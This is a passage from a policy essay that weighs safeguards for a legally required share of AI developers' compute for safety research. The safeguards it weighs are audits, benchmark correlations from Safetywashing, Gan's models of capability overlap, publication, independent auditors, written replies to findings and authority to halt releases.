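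Even if reviewers recognised relabelled work perfectly, a single sample of 30 would give only a rough estimate of the relabelled share, with a plausible range of about 15% to 49%. If the company published a fresh sample every two weeks for a year, the range would narrow to about 29% to 35%. This favours many small checks over one large yearly audit, provided each sample is independent and the reviewers can read more than the company's own descriptions.

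This kind of check would miss the 7 unused points, because the studies really are safety research. Someone would have to ask who received each finding and what they did with it. Sometimes they will have had good reason to do nothing. A study may find no problem, or it may concern systems that nobody has built yet, as the Superalignment team's research did. A company whose every project led to a decision might be avoiding difficult questions. An auditor should worry more about serious findings that never reached anyone with the power to act, or that reached such people repeatedly and got no response.

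### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

An auditor might check whether the company's models score better on safety tests instead of judging each project. This could reward work on capabilities rather than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in capabilities as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and combined their scores on 12 tests of general ability into a single capabilities score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They treated anything under 40% as low.

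| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | The model copes with deliberately tricky language questions | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench | The model gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users choose the model's answers over another model's | 62.1% |
| Tree of Attacks | The model resists automated attempts to bypass its safety training | −42.8% |
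| WMDP, biosecurity | The model lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability, so a company could improve its score on one of these just by training a larger model. Other correlations were negative, which shows that more capable models were not safer in every way. They contained more information that could help someone make a biological weapon.

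These models are more than two years old, and the correlations may have changed. A high correlation does not prove that a project was capabilities research, and a benchmark with a low correlation may still not be useful. But if a property improves anyway as models become more capable, research on it is probably a poor use of compute reserved for safety. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will persist in larger models.

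They describe three ways safetywashing happens. People assume that anything from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is safety research. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching. And researchers describe their projects in the terms that grantmakers favour. A floor would strengthen the first two, because all of a safety team's output would have legal value and the company would be under scrutiny.

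One remedy is to compare safety methods on the same model, so that a new method gets credit only for the improvement it adds. Ren and colleagues warn that later researchers have often ignored norms like this. A regulator could require the comparison, but many kinds of safety research do not produce a benchmark score.

A legislature could instead define safety research by an agreed list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, could serve as that list. No single company could easily broaden it, although frontier developers were among the contributors. But the organizers updated the list after a year, partly because AI agents had become more capable and more common, and a list written into law would go out of date just as quickly.

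The overlap that causes problems for benchmarks also causes them for compute. More recently, researchers have therefore studied what happens when a company spends its reserved compute hours on safety research in good faith and capabilities improve as a by-product.

### When safety research speeds up capabilities

Gan models a single developer that divides its growing compute among capabilities research (50% at the start), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). The developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Without extra safety work, the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75%, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's worked example and does not offer as a forecast.

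In the model, the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of its compute. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half rises with the square root of safety compute, so doubling safety compute speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. The regulator can see how the developer uses every chip and can enforce the compute shares, so nobody relabels capabilities research as safety research.

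To represent overlap, Gan lets each unit of safety compute advance capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capabilities compute would. If *c* is the share for capabilities and *s* the share for safety, the pace of progress relative to the original allocation is

√[(c + 0.2s) ÷ (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05)].

Suppose a 25% floor takes all its extra compute from capabilities research, which falls from 50% to 30%. Progress would slow to 77% of its original pace without overlap, but only to 83% with it. If 8 of the 25 points were also relabelled capabilities work, as at the invented company, the pace would be 90%. An audit that catches relabelling would not remove the overlap.

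Overlap also makes it harder to set the right share in advance. In one version of the model, the regulator must choose fixed shares before knowing how safety research works, and must limit how much service customers lose. It chooses 14.5% for safety and leaves capabilities research at 50%. The chance of a catastrophe then falls to about 58%, with or without overlap.

But a regulator who knew about the overlap could have brought it down to about 53%. Faster progress gives customers better models sooner, so the regulator could have taken more compute from them for safety without exceeding the limit on lost service. Without overlap, fixing the shares in advance made the result at most 0.28 percentage points worse.

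The productivity of the research matters far more to the final risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the same shares of compute reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 97.9% to 96.8%. A developer in that position would comply perfectly and achieve almost nothing, which is means–ends decoupling. The percentages depend on invented assumptions, but the comparison shows that a share of compute can be a poor measure of safety.

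A direct limit on risk has the same difficulty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a case in which the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times before the deadline. Nobody could promise that without knowing at least the minimum productivity of safety research.

Gan mainly asks whether the compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. The answer depends heavily on how much customers gain once development is finished and how much compute research already uses. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. At that level, in Gan's model, it is better to take the extra safety compute from capabilities research. This may sacrifice less value, but it takes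 chips from the researchers who could most plausibly describe their work as safety research.

### AI agents as researchers and as checkers

EconoTimes reports that AI-driven work took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, roughly twice the share for safety. The nonprofit evaluator METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI itself, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

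Many safety experiments are well-specified tasks, such as running a known test on a new model or repeating a study with different settings. With AI agents, such work should take much less staff time. In the past, a company that wanted to fill a quarter of its compute with safety experiments would have needed enough researchers to design and run them. With agents, a few people could fill that compute with experiments that nobody plans to use. This does not show that any developer does so, and agents could equally help a serious team do more good research.

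Agents may also make relabelling easier to detect. They leave transcripts, and Dean and Larsen's database would record which agent started each job. AI classifiers could review far more entries than human auditors, and other agents could repeat a sample of experiments to see whether the results hold. But a classifier made by the developer under audit might miss the same things as the developer's staff.

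Checking whether anyone needed an experiment is harder to automate. An AI agent can confirm that code runs and that a result is correct, but it would need access to meetings, messages and release decisions to learn whether the result mattered. AI checking would therefore probably help more with the invented company's 8 relabelled points than with its 7 unused ones.

### What publication would catch

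Publication makes relabelling harder and lets outside researchers look for mistakes and build on the results, but only if someone reads them. Investors could have learned from company filings that many buyback and pay plans went unused, yet they still rewarded the announcements. Research using a quarter of a frontier developer's compute could produce more material than independent researchers have time to examine.

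The main drawback of publication is that it can help competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers study internal data but kept the right to remove confidential information from the report. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

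That assessment was about the speed of AI development, so it was probably more sensitive than an average safety paper. Still, the same argument could apply to any safety research that also improves capabilities. Lifland and colleagues support slowing US developers partly because Chinese companies would then have weaker algorithms to steal, and publishing such research would work against that aim. Some studies also describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit. A publication rule needs exceptions for these cases, but if companies decide what the exceptions cover, they could withhold the work that outsiders most need to see.

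As a partial solution, METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. Under a floor, an auditor could read the withheld research and publish how much compute it used and why it was secret. Readers would then at least know how much of the reported 25% outsiders could not check.

Publishing safety research does not make a company use its own findings. Even Anthropic, which has supported state transparency laws, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough.

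### Auditors the developer does not choose or pay

The Gujarat experiment gives the best evidence for independent auditors. Repeat measurements like those in the experiment could confirm how much compute a company used, but not whether the work was safety research.

Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the approach self-regulatory and reports that it relies on independent audits and internal controls.

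The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with standards for controls and board reviews to follow in January (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). As Gan points out, the agreement sets no minimum for safety compute, so the auditors would have no required share to verify.

Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It still depends on the companies, because Anthropic invited METR in and could decline to do so again. Under a research floor, a regulator could assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and give them a legal right of entry.

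*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI company and the businesses that buy access to its AI and build on it. In its model, audits and fines increase investment in safety without using public money, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but they use public money. The model is about how much companies invest, so it doesn't show that the research they fund would be useful.

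The most serious difficulty is finding auditors who are both independent and able to recognize a bad project. The people who know frontier research best often work for the companies, used to work for them or hope to. Auditors from elsewhere might reject a worthwhile project because it is unusual. Sending each disputed project to several reviewers and publishing the reasons for rejections would help, but would also slow the audit.

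### A duty to answer findings

A floor could also require a named manager to reply in writing, by a deadline, whenever safety researchers report a finding that affects a training run or a release. The reply would have to say what will change or why nothing will. Of the safeguards considered here, this one most directly targets the invented company's 7 unused points.

The experience of the university's safety coordinators, who had to explain exceptions to each other every week, offers some support for this, as does the Columbia inquiry. If NASA's managers had been required to write down why they refused the engineers' request for images, someone might have questioned their assumption that nothing could be done about serious damage. But this is hindsight, and managers under pressure could have written a confident reply and carried on.

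The duty to answer warnings would use very little compute, but it would create legal risk, because a written warning that managers rejected would be powerful evidence in a lawsuit after an accident. Company lawyers might then encourage researchers to raise concerns in conversation, or to phrase them so mildly that they needed no answer. A legislature could reduce this problem by protecting good-faith replies from some kinds of liability, but families of accident victims would have reason to object.

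A company's written replies to its researchers' findings could also become a formality, like QinetiQ's sign-off on the Nimrod safety case, if a regulator only counted them. The regulator would do better to pick a few replies each quarter, interview the researcher and the manager, and check whether a promised change appeared in the model's training or tests. It would also need to look at how often the company rejected findings, since a company that always agreed with its researchers in writing might be ignoring them in practice.

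### Authority over training and release

A manager can respond to every research finding and still release a dangerous model. The remaining safeguard is to let someone outside the product team stop a training run or release until the company has dealt with a problem.

Gan notes that Anthropic told investors it had delayed releases and limited the initial use of some models so that safety measures could keep up. Companies can be sued for false statements to investors, so this is stronger evidence than an ordinary announcement. But like OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, it does not show that safety staff could have delayed a release against the leaders' wishes.

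The contrast between the AI teams' safety leads and the banks' chief risk officers suggests that the person in charge would need a fixed safety goal as well as authority. If the chief executive tied that person's bonus to revenue, they might have authority in name only.

This safeguard could be far more burdensome than the others. A mistaken objection could delay a useful model for months while a competitor released a similar one with weaker protection. Companies would accept that burden more easily if every major developer faced the same rule and could appeal quickly to an outside panel. Even then, a safety officer might seldom object, because a false alarm is visible and expensive, while a missed danger may never come to light.

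Deciding at public release may also be too late. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones, and METR's findings suggest that this work is speeding up. An officer who could stop only public releases might have no say over a model that had been writing code and running experiments inside the company for months. Extending the officer's authority to internal use would address this, but every objection would then interrupt the company's own research, giving managers much more reason to resist.
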